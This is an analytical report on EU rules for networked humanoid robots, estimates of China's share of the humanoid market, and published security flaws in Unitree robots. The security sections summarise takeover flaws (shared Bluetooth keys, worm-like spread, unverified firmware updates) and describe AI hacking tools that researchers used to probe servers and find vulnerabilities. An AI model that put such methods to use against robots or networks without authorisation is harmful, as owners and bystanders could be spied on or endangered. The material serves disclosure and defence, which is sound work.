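McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* says the EU law covers products that connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or a network. That includes Unitree's G1. The act's first major duty took effect on 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Manufacturers must now report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They must give the first notice within 24 hours, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026).

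The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to assess whether a product meets the security requirements, attach the CE mark and keep the technical documents for at least ten years, according to Matheson's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Manufacturers can assess most products themselves, so a CE mark on a robot will not prove that an outsider has checked it for backdoors.

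The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Baker McKenzie lists autonomous mobile machines and AI among the new risks it addresses. According to Nemko's *EU Machinery Regulation*, the section on "protection against corruption" requires that connecting another device to a machine not create a hazard, and that manufacturers secure the control software against tampering. For example, a stranger should not be able to use a phone to make a humanoid swing an arm at someone.

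The date on which a particular robot first goes on sale in the EU therefore matters a good deal.

| Robot first sold in the EU | Machine safety law | Duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Before 20 January 2027 | Directive of 2006 | Reporting only |
| 20 January to 10 December 2027 | Machinery Regulation | Reporting only |
| From 11 December 2027 | Machinery Regulation | All |

A university that bought a G1 in the autumn of 2026 will gain little from the full Cyber Resilience Act. Products already on the market stay outside most of it unless someone substantially modifies them after December 2027, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. The reporting duty covers these products even after the manufacturer stops supporting them, but only for problems the manufacturer knows about, and the Act does not require it to search its old products for problems.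 The duty also excludes flaws that researchers have published but nobody has used in an attack, and telemetry that a robot sends to its maker by design, which is the main concern of people worried about spying.

Euro Security's *7 Tips for Manufacturers and Operators* describes a special category of hazardous products under the machinery rules, which covers machines that rely on self-evolving machine learning for their safety functions. It is unclear whether a G1 would qualify, because its balancing software learns in simulation before anyone buys the robot. Baker told Crowcroft that no written rule explains exactly how to put machines with industrial strength among people. The regulation sets goals, but the detailed standards are still being developed. According to Zhang, an international committee is still working on safety requirements specifically for humanoids. Such requirements might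 have kept the boy in Xinjiang at a safe distance from the robot that kicked him.

### The G1 on show in Berlin

Unitree exhibited the G1 at IFA, a consumer electronics fair in Berlin, in September 2026, less than two months after American regulators put foreign-made humanoids on their Covered List. The EU had no comparable import restriction, according to humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions*, which draws on a Tech Times report.

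The robot's appearance at the fair is good evidence that Germany had not banned it from public display, but a government could still forbid its army or ministries to buy one, and might not announce the ban. It is unclear whether any EU member has such a rule for Unitree. Ordinary companies and universities in Europe can mostly decide for themselves, and they have to weigh a base price of about $13,500 against security flaws that researchers had already published.

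## Figures behind the claim that China dominates humanoid robots

Low prices like the G1's have helped Chinese companies take most of the world market for humanoid robots. Estimates of their share range from about 80 to 90 percent for 2025 and from 95 to 97 percent for the first half of 2026, so the claim that China dominates is well supported. But the market is small, most of the robots go to laboratories, classrooms and stages, and research firms disagree widely about how many robots there are.

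### Counting the robots of 2025

The research firm Omdia has the lowest world total, 13,317 humanoids shipped, according to All About Industries' *Humanoid Robots*. Robotics & Automation News (2026) published Omdia's breakdown by manufacturer, in which the six named Chinese companies add up to 87 percent of the total and the three American ones to 4 percent. The Chinese share of about 90 percent that Reuters took from Omdia is therefore plausible.

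Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 80 percent of that year's installations were in China, regardless of who made the robots. IDC (2026), another research firm, counted more than 18,000 shipments. Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) reports that China makes 14,400 robots a year, or eight in every ten made worldwide, which implies a worldwide total of 18,000. An analyst at the bank UBS gave The Korea Times a figure of 18,600. The highest estimate, about 20,000 from Chinese companies alone, comes from a Chinese industry alliance, according to the industry site CNMRA.

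Two other sources give China's share without a world total. *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026) cites a figure of about 85 percent from the bank Barclays. *Embodied AI* (Chang, Arcesati and Junusova, 2026), a study for the Berlin research institute MERICS, puts Chinese production at 12,800 robots, or about 90 percent.

| Estimate for 2025 | Robots | Basis | Chinese share |
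|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia | 13,317 | Shipments worldwide | About 90% |
| Counterpoint Research | 16,000 | Installations worldwide | Over 80%, by location |
| IDC | Over 18,000 | Shipments worldwide | About 80%, if Xinhua used this count |
| UBS | 18,600 | Shipments worldwide | "The majority" |
| Barclays | No total | Humanoids worldwide | About 85% |
| Chang and colleagues | 12,800 | Production in China | About 90% |
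| Chinese industry alliance | About 20,000 | Shipments by Chinese companies | No share |

Sources disagree partly because they define "humanoid" differently. *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (Tarre, 2026) reports that IDC includes "semi-human" machines, which typically have a torso, a head and two arms. A robot on wheels can meet that description. Unitree (2026) excludes its two-armed wheeled robots from its own total and advises against adding different types together.

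The figures also depend on whether robots are counted when they are produced, delivered or installed. Unitree produced more than 6,500 humanoids in 2025 but delivered about 5,500, so counting production instead of deliveries would add about a thousand robots for that company alone. Tesla's share is nearly 5 percent in Counterpoint's count of installations but 1 percent in Omdia's count of shipments, probably because Tesla keeps most of its robots for its own use. Chang and colleagues give almost the same number for humanoids made in China and humanoids installed there. Both numbers are unlikely to be right if Chinese companies sold about 30 percent of their humanoids abroad, as CNMRA reports.

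Analysts also had to guess at some companies' sales. Unitree didn't publish a figure for 2025 until 22 January 2026, after Omdia had estimated it at 4,200. Shen compares the two figures in *Unitree says 2025 humanoid robot shipments topped 5,500, beating forecasts*. Replacing Omdia's estimate with Unitree's figure raises Omdia's total to about 14,600, which may be where some accounts get their figure of 14,500.

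### Unitree or AgiBot?

A company's share depends on which world total is used. Unitree's 5,500 robots are 38 percent of a total of 14,500 but only 30 percent of the UBS total of 18,600. AgiBot's 5,168 are 36 percent of the first total and 28 percent of the second. Taking Unitree's share from one source and AgiBot's from the other could make either company look well ahead.

TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) reported that Omdia ranked AgiBot first in 2025 shipments, but that ranking relied on the low estimate for Unitree. Caixin's *Unitree Defends Robot Sales as Rival Claims Market Crown* (2026) described the dispute that followed and noted that the industry has no common standard for these claims. AgiBot's range includes wheeled models, so counting only walking robots would probably favor Unitree. Unitree later repeated its figure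 in its listing prospectus, which makes it more credible than a press statement would. Unitree probably shipped more walking humanoids than AgiBot in 2025.

AgiBot has since overtaken Unitree as the largest manufacturer of humanoid robots. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) cites IDC figures of over 8,600 humanoids for AgiBot and roughly 5,000 for Unitree in the first half of 2026. *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (TechNode, 2026) gives 8,400 and 5,900.

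### Shipments after the gala

Estimates for the first half of 2026 are even further apart. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint, and over 30,000 from the Chinese alliance, again for Chinese companies alone. IDC's total is nearly 25,000. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports that another Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000. The two largest figures come from organisations that promote the industry, so the analysts' range of 19,000 to 25,000 is safer.

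TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) describes IDC's figure as the share of robots that China shipped, but Koetsier explains that Chinese customers bought about 78 percent of the robots, while Chinese companies made 95 percent.

In *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues (2026) warned that Chinese companies have reasons to exaggerate, since buyers can collect subsidies and start-ups want to advertise large orders. They prefer to judge Chinese robots by their sales abroad, where the competition is fairer. About 22 percent of the robots in IDC's count went to customers outside China, and foreign companies made only 5 percent of the world total. Chinese companies must therefore have supplied at least 17 of those 22 points,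 or about three-quarters of the market outside China. By this test China's lead is real, though sales may understate the strength of American companies that build robots for their own use.

Unitree depends on those foreign customers more than AgiBot does. It earned 43.65 percent of its main-business revenue overseas in 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) reports that AgiBot had over 45 percent of a Chinese market of about 19,000 robots. That is around 8,600 robots, nearly all that AgiBot shipped.

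The gala's effect on Unitree's sales is hard to see. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* calls the 2025 and 2026 gala acts "key market validation", and CGTN reported a jump in robot orders on a shopping platform during the show, but neither says how many robots Unitree sold as a result. According to Xinhua, the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 48.5 percent higher than a year before. It had more than quadrupled in 2025. A surge in orders after the gala should have made revenue grow faster, although falling prices could hide part of an increase in units sold.

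Unitree forecast shipping up to 20,000 humanoids in 2026. It shipped 5,000 to 5,900 in the first half, about as many as in all of 2025, so to reach 20,000 it would need to ship at least 14,000 more by the end of December. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) gives Unitree's third-quarter revenue as 665 million yuan, only about 15 percent above the average of the two previous quarters. Unless the company has switched to much cheaper robots, it will probably fall well short of that forecast.

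### Who buys them

eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*, citing the prospectus, reports that research and education brought in 73.6 percent of Unitree's humanoid revenue, and industrial applications only about 9 percent. humanoid.guide puts the research and education share at 74 percent of 2025 sales and lists the buyers as universities, research institutions and individual developers.

Even the 9 percent is mostly not factory work. The blog Live in the Future quotes a passage of the prospectus that attributes 50 to 70 percent of industry revenue to robots that guide visitors around companies. If both percentages refer to the same category, manufacturing and inspection bring in at most 3 to 5 percent of humanoid revenue. *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至* (张, 2026) reports that Unitree earned 868 million yuan from humanoids in 2025. At the company's average price, perhaps 150 to 250 of its 5,500 robots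 would then have gone to manufacturing and inspection.

A university's purchase of a G1 to study balance is not evidence that the robot can replace a worker. Unit counts also give a small humanoid that dances in a shopping centre the same weight in China's total as one that sorts parts for three shifts a day.

State customers also add to the total. Chan reports that many of the orders placed in China in 2025, worth more than 2 billion yuan, came from state-owned companies that wanted robots for power plants, data centres or entertainment. Grant-Chapman and colleagues point out that China Mobile, a state telecommunications company, bought $17 million worth of humanoids from Unitree, AgiBot and others while holding a stake in Unitree. Such orders help manufacturers expand, but they are weaker evidence that the robots are useful than a purchase by a factory owner who has to earn the money back.

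By IDC's count, about 69 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to laboratories, classrooms, stages and data centres, down from 83.8 percent. That leaves about 7,700 robots for other uses, compared with about 2,900 in all of 2025 if the earlier percentage applies to that whole year. These uses include tourism and retail as well as factories, so some of the growth may be in robots that work as tour guides. Tao and Zhang relay the industry body's claim that companies have moved past small trials into routine deployment. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports the same shipment figure but describes the robots as working on trial factory lines.

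### Price and the cost of a G1

Chang and colleagues list the G1 at about €11,650, Tesla's Optimus at about €25,800 and Boston Dynamics' Atlas at more than €120,000. They call the three comparable, but the G1 is the size of a child and, according to humanoid.guide, can carry only about 3 to 5 kilograms in each arm.

The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025, according to eWeek. It fell partly because the small G1 replaced the full-size H1 as the main seller, but Unitree also makes its robots cheaply. *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* (郑, 2026) reports that the company designs its own core parts and had a gross margin of 63 percent on humanoids in 2025, meaning that a robot that sold for 100 yuan cost about 37 yuan to make.

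A Korean teardown, in which engineers take a product apart and price its components, supports this. 서울신문's *1800만원 로봇, 부품값 882만원… 핵심은 ‘데이터’* (2026) put the G1's parts at about 8.82 million won, roughly half its price of around 18 million won, before assembly and development. Unitree therefore does not seem to be selling the G1 at a loss to drive out competitors, though state support may lower its costs. The newspaper's industry sources thought the robot's real value was in its control software and accumulated data, which a rival cannot copy by buying the same motors.

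Prices across the industry have moved less steadily. Koetsier cites a fall in IDC's average price from around $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year as a sign that robots are becoming more affordable. But the IDC figures CGTN reported for 2025, about $440 million in revenue from around 18,000 robots, work out to some $24,000 each. By that measure, the average has risen again, perhaps because customers bought larger machines.

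A factory robot's price matters only in relation to its output. Chang and colleagues cite a Chinese brokerage's estimate that a humanoid makes commercial sense at 160,000 yuan or less, because a worker costs 80,000 yuan a year and the buyer wants the money back in two years. Most Chinese industrial humanoids cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. The calculation assumes that the robot does as much as the worker. At half the output, a robot on a single shift could cost at most 80,000 yuan, less than the cheapest G1 in their comparison. A second shift would bring the limit back to 160,000. UBTech's own estimates of its robots' efficiency have ranged from 30 to 50 percent, so even the cheapest humanoids are hard to justify on these terms.

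### Parts and patents

China's supply chain is probably a bigger advantage than any single robot. The country's electric car industry already makes batteries, sensors and motors in huge numbers, and robot companies can adapt them. Grant-Chapman and colleagues cite an estimate that the materials for a robot arm cost less than half as much in China as in the United States.

Chang and colleagues write that China controls 63 percent of the key companies that supply humanoid parts. This figure is a share of companies, so it doesn't mean that China makes 63 percent of the parts or could cut off that share of the supply. Some of the hardest components to make still come from elsewhere. Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90 percent of the special ball screws that turn a motor's rotation into precise straight movement. In a Chinese ranking of competitiveness in key components, Japan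 received an A, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C.

China leads in humanoid patents as well as shipments. In September 2026, *China tightens humanoid patent grip with 60% share* (Byun, 2026) reported that China held 60.8 percent of humanoid patents at the world's five largest patent offices, up from 51.8 percent in 2024. The United States had 21.8 percent and South Korea 4.6 percent. China also held 66.3 percent of patents on robot foundation models, which are large AI models that help a robot learn new tasks. The data came from the office of Lee Jeong-heon, the politician who took two Chinese humanoids into a parliamentary audit in October.

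A patent count gives trivial and important inventions the same weight, and one of the five offices is China's own, where Chinese companies file most often. The numbers for recent applications are also provisional, because offices usually wait 18 months before publishing them. Byun adds a more useful comparison, in which a Korean institute scored each country's technology against an American level of 100. In advanced autonomous manipulation, the skill that factories need but the gala barely tested, China rose from 79 in 2022 to 90 in 2024, while South Korea fell from 85 to 80. These scores depend on judgement, but they suggest that China is gaining in quality as well as volume.

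### Dependence on Nvidia

China is weakest in the software and computers that control the robots. Chang and colleagues found that most leading Chinese humanoid companies use Nvidia products. Nvidia's Isaac software simulates and trains robots, and its Jetson modules are small computers that go inside them. Unitree trains complex movements in Isaac Lab, so it may well have used American software to prepare the kung fu routine.

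US export controls could make this dependence a problem for Unitree. They have mostly targeted the chips that train AI models in data centres, not the kind in Jetson modules, but Chang and colleagues warn that this may change as the modules become more powerful. Unitree lists export controls among the risks in its prospectus, according to an English translation by saranormous (2026). The company also plans to put nearly half of the planned investment into AI models for the robots' "brain" and movement, which suggests that it thinks it is behind in these areas.

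In June 2026, Nvidia and Unitree announced a closer partnership. They combined Unitree's H2 Plus, a full-size humanoid, with Nvidia's Isaac GR00T software in a standard robot for research institutions. Critics in China objected that technology and data could leak to the United States and that China would become more dependent on an American supplier, according to the OECD's *NVIDIA-Unitree Humanoid Robot Collaboration Sparks National Security Concerns in China*, an AI-written entry in a database of AI risks. The entry records no actual harm.

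Critics in China and the United States each worry that the other country's technology will send data abroad, and here they are worried about the same robot. The partnership also weakens the simplest claim that China dominates humanoid robots, since Unitree relied on Nvidia for the robot's brain because it had nothing as good. Nvidia chose Unitree's robot because few others were as cheap and available.

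### The share listing and fears of a bubble

For its Shanghai listing on 19 August 2026, Unitree sold shares at 150.80 yuan each and raised 6.1 billion yuan, more than the 4.2 billion it had planned. Xinhua reported that the shares opened at 1,100 yuan, up 629 percent, before falling sharply. At the opening price, Unitree's approximately 404 million shares were worth roughly 445 billion yuan, more than 260 times its 2025 revenue.

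*Chinese company flexes dominance in robotics space with splashy stock market debut* (Pak, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, treated the listing as a show of strength. The listing gave Unitree money for research and made it easier to raise more. But the opening price mainly reflected hopes for future profits, and the company offered only about a tenth of its shares, so a fairly small group of buyers could push the price up. Unitree is profitable, which is unusual in this industry. Global Times reported a net profit of 387 million yuan for the first nine months of 2026.

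Warnings that the industry was growing too fast began before the gala. In December 2025, Tobin and Wu reported in the New York Times article *Concerns are growing that China’s robotics industry is moving too fast* that the government, in warning about a bubble, had mentioned a risk of "highly repetitive products". Investors had put over $5 billion into humanoid start-ups that year, as much as in the previous five years combined. PK Tseng, an analyst at the research firm TrendForce, told them that companies without uses for their robots "don't know where to sell them".

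The Chinese alliance's figures suggest that the market is crowded. Nine companies account for at least 17,000 of the roughly 20,000 humanoids the alliance counted in 2025. If China had about 140 manufacturers, the other 130 shipped an average of about 15 to 25 robots each, too few for most of them to survive on. Chang and colleagues describe a price war in which many companies are quickly spending their money, and Xinhua counted 46 robotics-related companies waiting to list in Hong Kong alone.

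A crash would hurt investors and close many of these companies, but it would not necessarily end China's lead. Grant-Chapman and colleagues expect the winners of such a contest to gain commercial experience from it, and Chang and colleagues note that China's electric car makers went through something similar before becoming strong exporters. The timing of mass adoption is much less certain. IDC expects annual shipments to pass 750,000 by 2030, about 40 times its count for 2025. In *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*, the International Federation of Robotics rules out mass adoption of humanoids as universal helpers in factories or homes in the near or medium term. If the federation is right, manufacturers can meet IDC's forecast only by selling hundreds of thousands of humanoids for other uses.

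## Security tests of Unitree robots

Unitree's G1 robot is a networked computer with cameras, microphones and motors. Since 2025, security researchers have found serious flaws in it and in the company's robot dogs. Their work is strong evidence that strangers could have taken control of these machines, and good evidence that the G1 sends data about its condition to servers run for Unitree. It does not show that Unitree built the robots to spy, or that the Chinese government has used them to spy.

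News reports often conflate four claims that each need their own evidence: that the robots have vulnerabilities, that they send telemetry to Unitree, that Unitree meant to spy, and that a government used the data. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider read data from a device or take control of it, but it does no harm until someone exploits it. A robot can send telemetry to its maker without having any such flaw. Proving that Unitree meant to spy would require evidence such as an internal document, and proving government use would require a record of an agency obtaining the data. Researchers who take apart a robot and watch its network traffic are unlikely to find either.

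### The remote-access service in the Go1

In spring 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who had earlier found flaws in DJI drones, reported that Unitree had installed a remote-access service on its Go1 robot dog without telling owners. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, anyone who found a public web interface could, without logging in, see where the dogs were and watch live video from any that were online. If the owner had kept the default password, a stranger could also control the dog. The two men confirmed this on each other's robots. They also found that Go1s at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon could have been exposed at some point, but they did not find that anyone had spied on them.

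Of the findings about Unitree, this one best fits the term "backdoor", meaning a hidden way into a device that somebody built in, whether or not for spying. The flaw was real and video could leave the robot, but it is less clear whether Unitree intended this. The chairman of the US House committee on China called the breach intentional, while Makris told Axios he could not tell whether Unitree had wanted a surveillance tool or had just been guilty of "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming".

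Unitree shut the service down. In a statement carried by TechBullion, it accepted that the Go1 had a vulnerability but blamed hackers who had illegally obtained a management key. It said a third-party company, Zexi Cloud, stored and controlled the key. A stolen key may explain how outsiders got in, but Unitree chose the supplier, and the theft does not explain why owners had never heard of the service. The company also said its newer robot dogs and its humanoids used a more secure version. Those robots may well have been safe from this flaw, but the same two researchers soon found another way to break into them.

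### UniPwn, the Bluetooth flaw

Makris and Finisterre published the second flaw, which they called UniPwn, on 20 September 2025. It affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the H1 and G1 humanoids. The US National Vulnerability Database lists the same four models in its entry *CVE-2025-35027* and attributes the flaw to software they share.

The robots use Bluetooth to help a new owner connect them to Wi-Fi. Unitree had protected this step with the same secret keys in every robot, so anyone who learned them could pose as an authorised user from a short distance away and take complete control. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* called this the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid, as far as the magazine knew. The researchers described the flaw as "wormable" because a hijacked robot could find and take over other Unitree robots in range. The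 demonstration attack they published only made a robot restart.

UniPwn is evidence only of a flaw. An attacker could have used it to plant software that sends out data, but Unitree would not have been the one sending it. Makris asked whether the company was introducing such flaws on purpose or through sloppy development, and said that "both answers are equally bad". That may be true for an owner whose robot gets hijacked, but the difference matters a lot to a government deciding whether to trust the company, because a careless manufacturer can improve.

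The researchers first reported their findings to Unitree in May, made little progress, and heard nothing more after July. Unitree did not respond publicly until 29 September, nine days after publication, when it said on LinkedIn that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

### What the G1 sends home

The claim that the G1 sends data to China comes mainly from Alias Robotics, a Spanish robot security company. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, the company's founder, Mayoral-Vilches (2025), describes taking a G1 apart, copying its files and monitoring its connections. On 9 September 2025 he captured ten minutes of outgoing messages just before the robot encrypted them.

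Every five minutes the robot sent a message of about 4.5 kilobytes. Each message contained the battery's charge and temperature, the robot's orientation, the position and temperature of its joints, the programs that were running, and how much memory and processing power they used. The robot connected to its servers within five seconds of starting up and reconnected automatically after an interruption. Mayoral-Vilches found no notice to the owner, no request for consent and no way to opt out.

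The robot does send data out, but it is much less certain that this includes sound and pictures. Mayoral-Vilches lists audio and visual data in his opening summary of what the G1 transmits, but the sample message he prints contains neither. In a shorter paper on the same robot, *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) list the microphones, camera and lidar as "surveillance channels" but admit that their limited inspection "didn't allow us to confirm this". They did establish that the robot captures sound continuously and passes sound and video around internally without encryption, a serious flaw that could let someone on the same local network listen in. They also established that it carries software that can stream video to the cloud, but nobody has shown it doing so.

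The traffic figures in the longer report are also evidence against constant streaming. Mayoral-Vilches gives a rate of 1.03 megabits per second to the main server, which would total about 77 megabytes in ten minutes. But he reports that the robot sent it only 187,378 bytes in that time, roughly 400 times less. The 1.03-megabit rate is probably the connection's speed during short bursts. Ten minutes of speech compressed to 8 kilobits per second, about the quality of a phone call, would be about 600 kilobytes. The robot sent only about 215 kilobytes to its two telemetry servers combined, so it cannot have been sending them continuous sound of that quality, let alone video.

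These findings do not fully rule out security concerns about the G1, because two or three status messages account for less than a tenth of its traffic to the main server and neither paper explains the rest. The robot's chat service also connected to another server, and the researchers do not report how much data it sent.

Mayoral-Vilches says the telemetry servers are in China's network infrastructure. But the settings he found on the robot list one address for China and a different default address for other countries, so there is some doubt about where foreign customers' data goes.

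Mayoral-Vilches's evidence of intent is weaker still. Unitree clearly meant the robot to report its condition, since the five-minute interval is a setting. He argues that Unitree also meant the reporting to be covert, because the telemetry programs restart after being stopped and encryption prevents owners from changing the settings. But a manufacturer could want battery and motor data for maintenance, and could encrypt its settings to stop competitors from copying them. In an earlier chapter, he praises the same encryption as an investment in protecting intellectual property and user data.

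He points out that Chinese law can require companies to give the government data on request. That is a good reason to keep a G1 out of confidential meetings, but he offers no evidence that any agency has asked for the robot's data.

The team also installed an AI hacking tool on the G1 and used it to look for weaknesses in Unitree's servers. The tool mapped the connections and found credentials that might have given it access, but the researchers did not break in. The experiment makes it plausible that a hijacked robot could be used to attack the network it is connected to. Mayoral-Vilches goes further and concludes that only AI can defend against such attacks. Alias would benefit if customers agreed, because it develops both the hacking tool and defensive software for robots.

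The researchers told Unitree about their findings before publication. The passage IEEE Spectrum quotes from the company's September statement mentions "network-related issues" but not telemetry. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, an article from CIIRC, a robotics institute at the Czech Technical University, notes that direct public evidence on the G1's data flows comes mainly from these two papers and that nobody has replicated it at scale across software versions.

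### How Recorded Future retold the findings

In May 2026 the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future brought the Go1, UniPwn and Alias findings together in *Hacking Embodied AI*, a short report for executives. The report contains no new tests of Unitree robots, so it does not independently confirm any of the four claims.

The report's main text says that the G1's data stream "potentially" included audio and video. A caption says, without that caveat, that researchers found the robot "quietly transmitting audio, video, and sensor data", and the summary also treats the transmission of audio and video as demonstrated. A manager who read only the summary and captions would believe something that the original researchers had said they could not confirm.

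Recorded Future's report ends with an invented scenario in which a munitions factory buys 100 foreign humanoids. The robots send camera and microphone recordings to the manufacturer's country, and an attacker then uses Bluetooth to walk them into a restricted area. The scenario may help a company plan its defences, but it is not evidence about Unitree. Recorded Future sells the kind of monitoring that the report recommends.

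At GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai, researchers reportedly hijacked robots by voice command and short-range wireless, and spread the attack to nearby robots, including some that were not in use. The demonstrations support Makris and Finisterre's warning that an attack could pass from robot to robot, and show that people inside China test these machines in public.

### The 38 flaws were in other companies' robots

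The 38 flaws cited in South Korea were found in three robots, none of which is a humanoid or made by Unitree. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined a Hookii robot lawnmower, a Hypershell powered exoskeleton that helps people walk, and a HOBOT window-cleaning robot, from makers in China and Taiwan. Readers of the article by 김 could easily assume that the flaws were in Unitree robots, because it does not name the robots and Alias had studied the G1 a few months earlier.

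The researchers gave their AI tool only each product's name and had it look for weaknesses under human supervision. It found 9 flaws in the lawnmower, 12 in the exoskeleton and 17 in the window cleaner. The tests took about seven hours in total, compared with an estimated 33 hours for human experts, but neither figure comes from a controlled comparison. The team rated the severity of the flaws itself and had no working attack for two of the exoskeleton flaws.

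A stranger nearby might be able to switch off the window cleaner's suction while it was on a window, which could be dangerous. One set of credentials gave access to all 267 Hookii lawnmowers connected at the time, and the lawnmower sent its location unencrypted every 30 seconds. This is firm evidence of a security flaw and a data flow at Hookii. The data went to an Amazon server in the United States, so a Chinese brand name does not reveal where a robot's data goes.

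The speed of the search is the finding that applies to Unitree. If AI can find flaws in an unfamiliar robot within hours, attackers need less expertise than before, and a company that takes months to answer a vulnerability report leaves its customers exposed for longer.

### What Unitree had repaired by late 2026

Unitree responded better to security researchers after UniPwn. In October 2025, Olivier Laflamme and a colleague bought a Go2 and found two ways to take it over. According to the timeline in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026), they wrote to Unitree on 29 October and received a reply the next day. The company had reproduced both attacks by 18 November, and on 19 November it opened a Security Response Center to receive such reports. Laflamme called the security staff prompt and respectful, though stretched extremely thin.

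In early November a researcher at a Chinese security lab posted Laflamme's confidential report on X, from a web address that Laflamme had given only to Unitree. Laflamme accepts that the post was an honest mistake, but the researcher should never have had the link. Anyone who has such a report before a fix is ready could use it to attack robots. Laflamme reports no sign that a government agency received it.

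Makris still did not trust Unitree. In February 2026 he worked through AHA!, a hackers' group in Austin, Texas, to publish a weakness in how the company protects its firmware, the built-in software that runs a robot. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) states that the group did not try to warn Unitree because of the company's "past hostility" to such reports. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an outsider could alter an update and a Unitree robot would accept it as genuine, and the problem appeared to affect every model then on sale. An attacker would also need a way to deliver the altered update.

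In August Laflamme disclosed two more flaws in the G1 EDU, a version of the G1 that Unitree lists as a separate model. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that one attack began over Bluetooth and relied on a mistake in Unitree's cloud service, which gave a robot's secret key to any customer who asked, without checking that they owned the robot. Laflamme showed that the attack could spread, but only between two G1s in one room. The mistake suggests that Unitree had by then stopped using one shared key for all its robots, which was the central weakness behind UniPwn.

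Unitree fixed the cloud service in July, before Laflamme published. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), the company released new firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, and paid Laflamme $6,700 in rewards. Laflamme has not checked the new firmware. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, lists versions up to 1.5.2 as affected, so owners may want to check that they have a later one.

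The latest entry is a critical Go2 flaw from 24 October. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) rates its severity at 9.4 out of 10 and reports no known exploitation.

| Made public | Robots | What an outsider could do | Repair by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Go1 | Locate the robot, watch its camera, sometimes control it | Unitree shut down the service |
| September 2025 | Go2, B2, G1, H1 | Take full control over Bluetooth | Unitree said most fixes were complete |
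| September 2025 | G1 | No attack needed: the robot sends telemetry | No change confirmed |
| February 2026 | Go2 | Take control over the local network | Blocked in newer standard versions, likely to stay open in EDU versions |
| February 2026 | Go2 | Take control through altered programs in the phone app | Fixed in firmware 1.1.13, according to Unitree |
| February 2026 | All models then on sale | Alter a firmware update | None confirmed |
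| August 2026 | G1 EDU | Take full control, in one case over Bluetooth | Cloud service fixed, firmware 1.5.5.0 reportedly blocks the attack |
| October 2026 | Go2 | Run commands on the robot | None confirmed, but the listed versions are older than 1.1.13 |

The only evidence for most of these fixes is a statement by Unitree or by one researcher. A fix also protects only the robots whose owners install it.

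### Is Unitree worse than other robot makers?

A robot can have a long list of known flaws because it is insecure or because many people have examined it. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. Few independent researchers can buy an Atlas or an Optimus to take apart, so a shorter list for those robots would be weak evidence that they are more secure.

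The Alias papers rate the G1 above the industry average. Mayoral-Vilches gives its security a B+ in one chapter and a B in another, and calls its design probably the most elaborate he has seen in a commercial robot. The grades deserve some scepticism, because his comparison table lists the G1 as having no hardcoded secrets, although his own team found an encryption key that was identical in every G1. But he also calls the robot a Trojan horse, so he had no obvious reason to overrate its security.

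American products have similar problems. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes three serious flaws in the Vision 60, a robot dog used by armed forces and made by the American company Ghost Robotics. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its camera feeds and steer it without logging in, and INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, had recorded no fix. A flaw in robot vacuums from the American brand Shark let one vacuum send commands to others and, on some models, open their cameras. The manufacturer fixed it in July.

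Unitree's security record does not look unusual compared with the rough baseline in a database that a group of robot hackers launched on 2 December. Of the 255 robot-specific flaws recorded there, about two-thirds could be exploited over a network without a login or any action by the user, and only half had a confirmed fix.

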